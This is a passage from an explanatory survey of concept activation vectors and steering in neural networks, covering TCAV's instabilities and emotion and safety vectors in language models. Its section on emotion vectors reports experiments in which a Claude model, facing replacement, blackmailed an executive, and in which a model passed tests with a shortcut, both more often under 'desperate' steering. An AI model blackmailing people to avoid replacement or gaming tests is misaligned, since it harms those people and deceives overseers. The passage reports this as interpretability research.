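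Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unknown concepts. They had no labelled examples of these, so they used AlphaZero's choices of moves instead. In each position, AlphaZero explores many continuations and chooses one. They compared the activations along the chosen line of play with those along worse lines, and searched for a vector that aligned more closely with the activations from the chosen line at every move. Among vectors that met this condition, they preferred those with few non-zero entries, to keep out irrelevant information. They concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, because these were more likely to involve concepts learned late in training.

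Most of the resulting vectors were not useful, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first checked whether the concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. The second checked whether the concept was new. They kept a vector only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than directions from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors and would leave about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

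They then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom held or had held a world championship title. Each grandmaster first solved about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

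| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that same square. The weakness made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later, and without it White would have been lost. A grandmaster described another idea from the same concept as useful but "not natural".

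All four grandmasters improved, but four people and about 100 answers are too few to establish much, and Schut and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. They note that the later puzzles may have been easier, and that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions could have separated this encouragement from learning a specific concept. The researchers made this comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions.

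The study also shows how a concept vector can be useful without a name. Schut and colleagues found their concepts hard to put into words, and the grandmasters learned from examples instead. That works for people who can spend hours on a few puzzles, but it would not help Thompson, who needs a written reason.

Human concepts may also become harder to detect in the deeper layers of a chess program, which determine its moves. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. But in Kim and colleagues' image networks, complex concepts became easier to detect in later layers. Those networks had learned to assign labels that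 people invented, which may explain the difference.

### Regions instead of directions

Every method so far relies on a straight boundary to separate a concept from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that a network's activations need not be arranged this way. Suppose a network places tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the other three, so the network can classify all four perfectly. But no straight line separates the striped animals (tigers and zebras) from the plain ones (lions and cows), so no single direction represents stripes, even though the striped and plain animals are in different positions.

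Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore use a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, and represent a concept by the region or regions where its examples cluster. Their score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside these regions. They tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, and compared the scores with the share of each class that people had labelled as having the concept. The correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for TCAR, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV.

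This comparison favours TCAR, because TCAV does not try to measure how common a concept is. TCAR's regions solve the problem of curved boundaries, but TCAR uses no gradients, so it shows only whether a class's activations lie where the concept is found. It does not show whether the concept affects the output, which TCAV was designed to test. If nearly all photographs of a bird species had leaves in the background, the class could get a high TCAR score for leaves even if the network ignored them.

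### Building concepts into the model

CAVs and regions both examine a network after training, and both fail if it never learned the concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) instead train a network to predict a list of concepts first, then use only those predictions to produce its answer. For example, a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays first estimates ten features, such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint. If a radiologist sees that a predicted bone spur is actually a flaw in the image, she can correct that prediction, and the model will update the grade.

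With this restriction, accuracy was similar for knees and slightly lower for birds. On the knee X-rays, the best bottleneck models had an average error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for a standard network. On photographs of 200 bird species, described by 112 attributes, the best bottleneck model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the standard network 17.5%. The bottleneck models were much better at predicting the concepts themselves, getting about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the standard network. CAVs come from the same kind of linear classifier as these probes, so they may also capture concepts poorly when a network had no reason to learn them.

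A concept bottleneck model cannot explain a model that a bank already uses, because the bank would have to train a new one. Training a bottleneck model also requires concept labels for the training examples. In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) identify the expert labour needed for labelling as an obstacle to wider use. Researchers have begun to use language models to supply the labels, and Li and Huai propose a way to measure the uncertainty of those labels and account for it in training.

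People do not necessarily make better decisions when they can inspect a model's concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 people in total. In the first, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. They were correct 76% of the time without help, 81% when they saw a model's answer, and 83% when they also saw its concepts, such as "time pressure". The model itself was right about 80% of the emails. The difference between 81% and 83% was not statistically significant, and letting people edit the concepts did not raise accuracy further.

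The concepts helped more when the model was wrong. On those emails, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the model's answer. In the second study, participants had to tell apart two species of sparrow, an unfamiliar task with concepts that are easier to check, such as a striped chest. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that bottleneck models improve decisions only when people find the task hard, can easily identify the concepts and change them to see what happens.

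## How concept scores can mislead

An auditor who runs TCAV twice on the same model, with the same concept and the same loan applications, may get a score of 0.7 the first time and 0.5 the second. The first score suggests that the concept tends to raise the logit for approval, and the second that it has no consistent effect. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, attribute such differences to the random examples that the classifier must separate from the concept examples, since each run draws new random examples. Repeating the analysis exposes this kind of error, but it doesn't expose errors in which the vector points in the same wrong direction on every run.

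### Scores that flip near zero

In the earlier example with four zebras, a 7-degree turn cut the TCAV score from 0.75 to 0.50. A new set of random photographs could cause that turn. The table shows how each image's sensitivity changes. Its last two columns use a gentler way of counting the same sensitivities, explained below.

| Image | Sensitivity, original CAV | Sensitivity, turned CAV | Soft vote, original CAV | Soft vote, turned CAV |
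|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| **Score for the class** | **0.75** | **0.50** | **0.69** | **0.71** |

Collecting more random examples makes a CAV more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau proved that, for several ways of fitting a CAV, using ten times as many random examples reduces its variance to about a tenth. They found the same pattern in experiments on images, tables, text, and combinations of images and text. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off or hardly fell.

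They blame inputs whose true sensitivity is at or near zero. Schnoor and colleagues put the problem into a formula. For one input, the chance that a CAV fitted to $N$ examples gives a positive sensitivity is

$$P(S>0)=\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the true sensitivity, $\sigma$ is the noise that a single example contributes, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $\mu$ is a tenth of $\sigma$, 100 examples give a positive result 84% of the time and 400 examples 98%. If $\mu$ is zero, the chance is 50% for any number of examples. The estimates bunch ever more tightly around zero, but half of them still fall on each side. Testing more images of zebras does not help much either, because they all share one CAV and tend to flip together.

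Averaging concept scores over many runs, as Kim and colleagues did, makes them more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. If the supply of random examples is fixed, they advise spreading the examples over several runs to get a stable score. To get a stable vector, for example for steering, they would use all the examples to compute a single difference in means.

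Splitting the examples across several runs gives an average that varies less but understates how consistently the concept raises the logit. In the case above, an auditor with 400 examples could fit one CAV to all of them and get a positive vote 98% of the time. Four runs with 100 examples each would average about 84% positive votes.

Schnoor and colleagues therefore propose to keep all the examples together and change how much each one contributes to the score. In their α-TCAV, a sensitivity $S$ contributes $\Phi(\alpha S)$ instead of 0 or 1, so a value near zero counts as roughly one half. With $\alpha = 5$, turning the CAV by 7 degrees moves the score for the zebras only from 0.69 to 0.71. The score rises because the third image's sensitivity, though still negative, is now much closer to zero, a change that doesn't affect the ordinary count.

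The 5 is arbitrary, and a sensible value depends on the size of the sensitivities. Schnoor and colleagues recommend dividing each sensitivity by its estimated standard error and applying $\Phi$. Under their assumptions, the vote is then the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. A gentler setting reproduces the expected average of several separate runs, with about a third less variance and only one CAV. When they tested ten attributes on ten bird species, the ordinary count varied most at every sample size. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so soft votes matter mainly for concepts whose effect is in doubt.

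Soft votes reduce the instability but do not remove it. For an input with a true sensitivity of zero, the version that gives probabilities is equally likely to produce any vote between 0 and 1, no matter how many examples went into the CAV. The variance of this vote is a third of the ordinary vote's. A fixed α would let the variance shrink toward zero as examples are added, but the score would no longer be a probability.

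The classifier also adds noise. Kim and colleagues' software used a support vector machine (SVM), whose boundary depends on the few examples closest to it, so a new random set can shift the boundary considerably. The difference in means depends on all the examples equally. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in 13 combinations of network and dataset. In 11 of them, scores varied less between runs with the difference in means.

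### When layers disagree

A CAV belongs to one layer, and so does its score. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether vectors for the same concept in two layers can be equivalent. Let $f$ be the part of the network that turns an activation $a$ in the earlier layer into one in the later layer. The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are equivalent if, for every input,

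$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

They proved that this is possible only if $f$ is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step of $v_1$. A trained network is unlikely to have that form. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, they searched directly for the vector in a later layer that best matched an earlier layer's vector for "striped", but a mismatch remained.

To see how this affects scores, Nicolson and colleagues generated a set of images called Elements. Each image contains several small objects with a chosen shape, colour, texture and position. A class follows a simple rule, such as "contains a solid red square", so a network that classifies accurately must be using the features in the rule. For that class, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the logit in one layer and lower it in the next. The classifiers behind the CAVs recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy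 in every layer, so the researchers could not use accuracy to decide which score to trust.

Such contradictions occur in a minority of cases. Nicolson and colleagues scored each pair of concept and class by how much the layers agreed on whether the concept raised or lowered the logit, from 0 for an even split to 1 for full agreement. Three layers against one would score 0.5. The average was 0.84 on Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Layers split evenly in 5.5% of cases on Elements and 2.1% on ImageNet, but 23% of cases on Elements and 14% on ImageNet scored 0.5 or less.

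Aslam and colleagues report strong agreement between layers, which seems to contradict this. They compared each layer only with the penultimate one, just before the logits, and measured agreement as 1 minus the average gap between the two TCAV scores. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the last few layers. The table shows their results for stripes and several animal classes in ResNet-50, whose layers are grouped into blocks.

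| Position in ResNet-50 | Agreement, difference in means | Agreement, SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Final block, last part | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Final block, middle part | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Final block, first part | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Previous block, last part | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Previous block, second-to-last part | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The two findings are consistent, because scores can be similar within the final block and still differ from those in earlier layers. Nicolson and colleagues saw the same shift in their ResNet-50, where stripes appeared to favour "tiger" and "leopard" in late layers but not in earlier ones. Even an agreement of 0.75 could mean that three concepts in four match perfectly and the fourth is completely reversed. Agreement can also be low near the end of a network. In a DenseNet, another image classifier, it was only 0.20 on photographs of faces one step before the penultimate layer.

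Some of the agreement is automatic. Only an averaging step separates the final block of ResNet-50 from its penultimate layer, and a difference in means passes through averaging unchanged. After that, the network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the activation plus a constant. The gradient of a weighted sum is the list of weights $w$, whatever the input, so every input has the same sensitivity:

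$$S(x)=w\cdot v$$

Aslam and colleagues point out that the TCAV score at such a layer can therefore only be 0 or 1. They use this to skip the calculations for individual inputs, which cut running time by 13% to 32% in their tests. Thompson's sensitivity would be identical to every other applicant's, so 10,000 applications provide no more evidence than one. A score of 1 may also reflect a tiny positive sensitivity.

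### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues studied entanglement, where a CAV labelled with one concept also contains another. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. In the first, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangles always appeared together. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" grew more alike with each version, until they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

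The middle version shows how this distorts a score. For the class "striped triangles", the network needed only texture and shape, but "red" also received a high TCAV score. Nicolson and colleagues doubt that the network used colour, because it correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images. This evidence is good but incomplete, because redness could raise the logit slightly without changing any decision, and this would still increase the TCAV score.

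Mutually exclusive concepts also become entangled. Each object in Elements has one colour, and the vector for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green". A high score for red might therefore partly reflect the absence of blue. In a bank's model, the vector for "janitor" might similarly encode "not an accountant".

The correlation can also come from the audit data rather than the training data. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) audited an image classifier using pictures with a timestamp pasted in. The training data contained no timestamps, so the network could not have learned to rely on them. In the audit pictures, however, the timestamp often appeared with another artefact that the network did rely on. If the total importance were split equally among the 18 concepts, each would get 5.6%. CAVs fitted with a classifier gave the timestamp between 0.5%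 and 11%, depending on the audit set, and CAVs based on averages gave it about 9%.

Their remedy, ICON, scores all the concepts jointly. It measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome, and assigns any shared part to the strongest contributor. The timestamp's share stayed below 1%. In simulated images with a known answer, ICON's error in the layer before the logits was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.39 for the best alternative. ICON also reports how much variation none of the listed concepts explains, which can help an auditor notice that something is missing from the list. Because ICON uses no gradients, Rane and colleagues judge whether the network relies on a concept by following its share from layer to layer up to the logits.

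Position can become part of a concept in the same way. If the stripes are on the left in all the example pictures, the CAV may stand for "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues checked this directly in a convolutional network, where both the activation and the CAV have a list of numbers for each region of the image. They measured the vector length of each region's part of the CAV. When the stripes in the examples were on the left, the parts for the left side were longest. Mirroring some of the example pictures at random can reduce the problem.

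They also compared vectors for different positions. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes on the left scored high, while vectors for stripes on the right often scored no higher than random ones. The network had evidently learned where the stripes had to be. The regional check does not apply to transformers, because they mix information between positions, but Nicolson and colleagues found preliminary signs that CAVs in transformers can also depend on position.

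### A good classifier can give the wrong direction

The vector that best separates two groups may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose an activation in the bank's model consists of two numbers. The first rises by 1 if the applicant has a manual job and also rises with the length of the application. The second rises only with length.

| Application | First number | Second number | First minus second |
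|---|---|---|---|
| Short, office job | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long, office job | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Short, manual job | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Long, manual job | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The first number alone does not separate office workers from manual workers, because it is higher for a long application from an office worker than for a short one from a manual worker. Subtracting the second number removes the effect of length and separates the two groups perfectly, so the best classifier points along (1, −1). But changing the job changes only the first number, so the concept lies along (1, 0).

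Suppose the logit for approval rises by 1 for each unit of the first number and by 2 for each unit of the second. A manual job then raises the logit by 1, but moving along the classifier's direction lowers it, since 1 − 2 = −1. The TCAV score is therefore 0 when it should be 1, and no amount of extra data would correct it.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call signals such as length distractors, a problem already known from brain imaging. Their solution is to turn the regression around. Instead of predicting the label from the activation, they predict the activation from the label:

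$$v_{\text{pattern}}=\frac{\text{cov}(a,t)}{\text{var}(t)}$$

Here $t$ is 1 for concept examples and 0 for the others. With only two labels, this pattern-based CAV is the difference in means, so each entry is the average change in one number when the concept is present. For the four applications, the CAV is (3, 2) − (2, 2) = (1, 0), which is the correct direction.

Pahde and colleagues first tested this on artificial data where the concept had no effect on the class. As they rotated the distractor, the sensitivity measured with the classifier's CAV changed, while the sensitivity measured with the pattern-based CAV stayed at zero. They then inserted known concepts into images and compared the CAVs with the resulting change in activations. Pattern-based CAVs matched that change better in all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined, even though the classifiers were better at telling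 the groups apart.

Another test used computer-generated birds, where a single part, such as the beak, defined each class. The networks had to use that part, so TCAV scores should be far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs reached the maximum distance in all three networks, but classifier-based CAVs did so in only one. Scores of 0 and 1 are equally far from 0.5, so this measure does not show whether the sign is right.

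Evidence from repairing a network supports the same conclusion. Pahde and colleagues trained a classifier to use a pasted timestamp as a shortcut, then retrained it with a penalty for sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. The timestamp's share of the relevance in saliency maps fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based vector, but only to 55% with the SVM's. Penalising sensitivity along a wrong vector should have little effect, so the larger drop suggests that the pattern-based vector represents the timestamp more accurately.

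Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers are still better at detecting whether a concept is present. The difference in means solves only the problem of distractors that are unrelated to the concept. If applications from manual workers were also shorter on average, the difference in means would include length. Tripathy and Buckmann avoided this in their mortgage experiment by using pairs of applications that were identical apart from the name.

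### What the examples really show

Much of a CAV's meaning depends on the images or texts chosen to define it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found that different collections of labelled images produced very different explanations, and that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. A network is unlikely to recognise a bedroom by a concept it can barely detect, so they recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. Their studies with people suggest using at most 32 concepts, because explanations with more become much less useful.

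The comparison set receives less attention but matters as much. Working with a skin-cancer classifier, Nicolson and colleagues replaced random comparison images with images that lacked the structure in question. The CAVs for the regular and irregular forms of a structure then often became the most similar pair. They suspect this happened because both vectors pointed away from the same comparison images.

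A plausible concept score doesn't establish which concept the vector represents. Aslam and colleagues tested networks that distinguish blond from other hair in photographs of celebrities, where 99.35% of blond people wear no necktie. "Necktie" scored 1 for the class "not blond", and they took this as confirmation that the CAV had the right direction. But most people with neckties in such photographs are presumably men, and a vector for "man" could produce the same score. Comparing men with and without neckties would help distinguish these explanations.

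Schnoor and colleagues made a similar comparison with their bird photographs. An attribute is more common in some species than in others, so a vector computed from all the photographs partly separates the species. They also computed a balanced version by taking the difference within each species and averaging the results. The two methods could give considerably different scores, and soft votes did not remove this discrepancy. With more examples, the error of some soft scores relative to the balanced version grew slightly, because there was less noise to obscure the difference in direction.

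With so many choices open to the analyst, people who want a particular score can also manipulate it.

### Checking against a known answer

TCAV's significance test cannot reveal most of these errors, because it varies only the random examples. A stronger check is to run TCAV on a network where the right answer is known. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, trained 16 networks to detect one visual feature each. They used pairs of images that differed in that feature but were similar in six others. TCAV ranked the right feature first, by their criteria, in 11 of the 12 convolutional networks and in none of the four vision transformers. This is a reason to test TCAV on transformers before relying on it there, although four small networks of one design do not show that it fails on transformers in general.

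Rahman and colleagues also trained a network on randomly shuffled diagnoses, so it had no real pattern to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 83% as large as the typical one for networks trained on real diagnoses. When they trained the same design from different starting points, TCAV's rankings of concepts agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.32. Another method, which predicts the logit from measured concepts, gave 0.98 for the same networks, so they were probably more alike than TCAV's rankings indicated.

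A known answer used to test TCAV has to be independent of the concept examples. TCAV passed one test only because the network's training data and the CAV's examples came from the same flawed labels. Default settings also need checking. With the defaults in Captum, a widely used software library, 95.8% of the TCAV scores were exactly 0 or 1.

Anyone reporting a TCAV score should therefore:

1. Describe both sets of examples, and match them on everything except the concept as far as possible.
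2. Use a pattern-based CAV to measure sensitivity, or explain why a classifier is more suitable.
3. Repeat the analysis with new random examples, and give the number of runs and the spread of the scores. If the score is near 0.5, add the sizes of the sensitivities or a soft score.
4. Report several layers, including those that disagree, and mark any layer where the score can only be 0 or 1.
5. Compare the CAV with those of related concepts, and check whether it depends on position.
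6. Run the same procedure on a network trained with shuffled labels and, if possible, on one trained to use a known concept.

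## Concept vectors in large language models

TCAV measures how a concept changes the logit for a class such as "zebra". A model that writes an email or an essay has no fixed classes, so it has no single logit to test. Tripathy and Buckmann avoided this problem by restricting their mortgage model's answer to "A" or "B". For open-ended text, researchers use steering, in which they add the concept's vector to the activations and look at how the writing changes.

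The examples that define a concept change too, from photographs to texts. One set of texts expresses the concept, and the other leaves it out or expresses its opposite. Most researchers then skip the classifier of the original CAV procedure and take the difference in means:

$$v=\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i}h_i^{+}-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j}h_j^{-}$$

Here $h^+$ and $h^-$ are activations from the two sets, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of activations in each. To detect the concept in a new activation $h$, researchers compute $h\cdot v$. To steer the model, they replace $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering.

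Suppose an engineer at Thompson's bank collects texts in which a loan officer suspects fraud and matching texts in which the officer trusts the applicant. The average activations are (3, 1) for the suspicious texts and (1, 1) for the trusting ones. Their difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. If the activation at the end of Thompson's application is (2.5, 4), its suspicion score is 2.5, which is closer to the suspicious texts' average of 3 than to the trusting texts' average of 1. Steering with $\alpha=-1.5$ moves the activation to (1, 4). If the model then approves the loan, the engineer knows that this direction can affect the decision.

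These calculations assume that a model represents each concept as a fixed direction in its activation space, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that probes can detect many concepts, each along a single direction, and that adding these directions to a model's activations changes what it writes.

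Even if the hypothesis is right, the directions can't all be independent. An activation with 4,000 numbers has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably represents far more concepts than that. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis that models represent the extra concepts along partly overlapping directions. Many other concepts would then slightly affect a score for suspicion.

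### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) made vectors for 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model wrote the texts used to make them, producing 1,200 short stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers prompted it to convey the emotion through actions, dialogue and thoughts, without using the word or a direct synonym.

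The researchers fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from the average for each emotion, so the vector for "desperate" represents what sets desperation apart from the other 170. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral dialogues, because unrelated features of a text had sometimes affected the scores.

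The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varied. The score for "afraid" rose as the dose became dangerous. When the text said a user was "not feeling" an emotion, early layers responded to the emotion word, but the emotion's score was near zero in late layers.

The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts where the user's feelings should differ from those in a suitable reply. Scores in the reply correlated at 0.87 with scores at the last token before it, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. In dialogues, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost at right angles to it, for the other person's. Both sets worked the same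 way for invented characters as for Claude and its user, so a high score for "afraid" is not enough to identify whose fear it is.

The arrangement of the vectors also resembles human ratings of emotions. The main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of the 45 emotions included in both studies. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check because they expect a much simpler analysis of the emotion words alone to show a similar pattern.

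Steering gives stronger evidence that the vectors influence the model's choices. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and the researchers used its choices to calculate each activity's Elo score, a rating used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would choose an activity raised by 212 points over a previously equal one about 77% of the time, and an activity lowered by 303 points about 15% of the time. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well each vector had predicted the model's preferences beforehand, which would be unlikely if adding any large vector had the same effect.

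Two further experiments tested for misconduct. In one, the model plays an email assistant that is about to be replaced and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. In the other, it has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than any honest solution can, but it can pass the tests with a shortcut that works only for the kind of list used in them. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail or the shortcut. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation, compared with about 40% in the mortgage experiment.

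| Steering, at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail experiment used an early version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

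Steering more strongly towards an emotion did not always produce more of the same behaviour. With "angry", blackmail peaked under weak steering. Under stronger steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the pleasantness of an emotion can't explain the results. When steering towards "desperate" led the model to take the shortcut, its written reasoning could remain calm and methodical, giving someone who read only the text no sign that anything had changed.

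Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they say their work does not address whether it could. They also do not claim that emotions have a special status among the concepts the model represents, or that emotion vectors are the only causes of blackmail and cheating. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical reading of the study, likewise treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete emotions.

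### A thousand concepts from two million stories

The same method works for other concepts and takes little human effort. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. The paper's dataset is called Feature Stories. For each pair, a person writes a one- or two-sentence description with help from language models. For example, one description contrasts an agent that works towards the intended goal with an agent that finds ways to get credit without achieving it.

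A language model then invents a situation and writes two stories about it, one for each side of the pair. Five languages, ten genres, ten situations and two story-writing models give 1,000 stories per side, and 2,072,000 across all pairs. The whole set cost about $500, or $0.48 for each pair's 2,000 stories. Because the two stories share a situation, language and genre, the effects of these shared features should mostly cancel out in the difference in means, as the rest of the application did when Tripathy and Buckmann changed only the name.

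Using explicit opposites also makes the meaning of a vector clearer. The direction for "honest" as opposed to "deceptive" differs from the one for "honest" as opposed to "tactful", so the label "honest" alone is ambiguous. Sofroniew and colleagues use a less specific contrast, comparing each emotion with the average of all the others.

Scherbakov and colleagues computed vectors for six open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and checked how many stories it takes to compute one. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random story with the concept scores higher than a random story without it (guessing gives 0.5). They also built two vectors from separate sets of stories and measured the cosine between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

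| Stories per side, for each vector | AUROC | Cosine between two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 500 | – | 0.994–0.995 |

With eight stories, the vectors already detect the concept well, yet they point 62 to 67 degrees apart. Both can be true if each vector is the sum of a shared concept direction and the accidental features of its own stories. With $s$ for the length of the shared part, $\sigma$ for the noise from a single story and $N$ for the number of stories, the expected cosine is roughly

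$$\cos(v_1,v_2)\approx\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2/N}$$

A cosine of 0.39 to 0.47 at eight stories then implies 0.91 to 0.93 at 128, as measured, and about 0.98 at 500, slightly below the actual figure. The accidental part of the vector barely affects detection because new stories do not share those accidents. It matters more for steering, which adds the entire vector to the model's activations. An engineer who checks only that a vector detects suspicion could therefore be steering mostly with noise.

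The vectors also worked on a language, a genre or a story-writing model that the researchers had left out, with a median AUROC of at least 0.993. All of those tests used synthetic stories. To test the vectors on real text, Scherbakov and colleagues took 128,000 chat conversations and 128,000 web passages, picked out the highest-scoring texts for each concept and had another language model judge whether the marked words expressed it. In each of the three model families, every pair had at least one confirmed example, and between 920 and 953 of the 1,036 pairs had at least 64. Formality was easy to find, and memory errors in code were among the hardest concepts to find. These results show that high scores can find text that expresses the concept, but the test did not measure how often a vector misses the concept or would raise a false alarm in ordinary use.

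To test steering, the researchers added each vector while the model answered neutral questions about the pair's theme. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, relevance and fluency, and they took the harmonic mean, which is low if any rating is low. Ratings of 1, 1 and 2, for example, give 1.2. At the best layer and strength for each model, the averages were 1.18 for Gemma 2 9B, 1.24 for Qwen3-8B and 1.27 for Llama 3.1 8B. In one answer about social mobility, steering Llama towards "helplessness" turned an encouraging post into a claim that people born poor rarely escape poverty.

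The readings can suggest what to investigate in longer tasks. In all three models, the score for fear rose as they tried to fix code that could not pass its tests, much as the score for "desperate" had in Claude. When Qwen3-8B solved mathematics and science problems, its readings shifted sharply towards confidence near the end of correct solutions but not incorrect ones. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a high score can come from a nearby or correlated direction, so a rising score for fear might reflect, for example, the growing number of error messages.

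### How far the linear hypothesis holds

Vectors that carry over to new languages and real text are good evidence that many concepts have a usable direction. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) found that emotion directions carried over across eight real-world datasets in five languages. They found these directions throughout the layers, whereas Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, traced emotion inference to specific regions of the model. These findings are compatible because later layers can carry information that only some layers process.

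Crabbé and van der Schaar's example of striped and plain animals shows that a concept need not have a single direction. If this were common in language models, methods that can learn curved boundaries should detect concepts much better than linear ones. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, provide a test. Their method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), has three steps:

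1. Fit a flexible predictor that judges whether an activation contains the concept from its distance to labelled examples.
2. At each example, calculate the gradient of the prediction with respect to the activation, to find the directions that matter most.
3. Measure the distances again, giving more weight to those directions, and repeat.

The second step combines the gradients $\nabla f(x_i)$ at the $n$ examples into a table:

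$$M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

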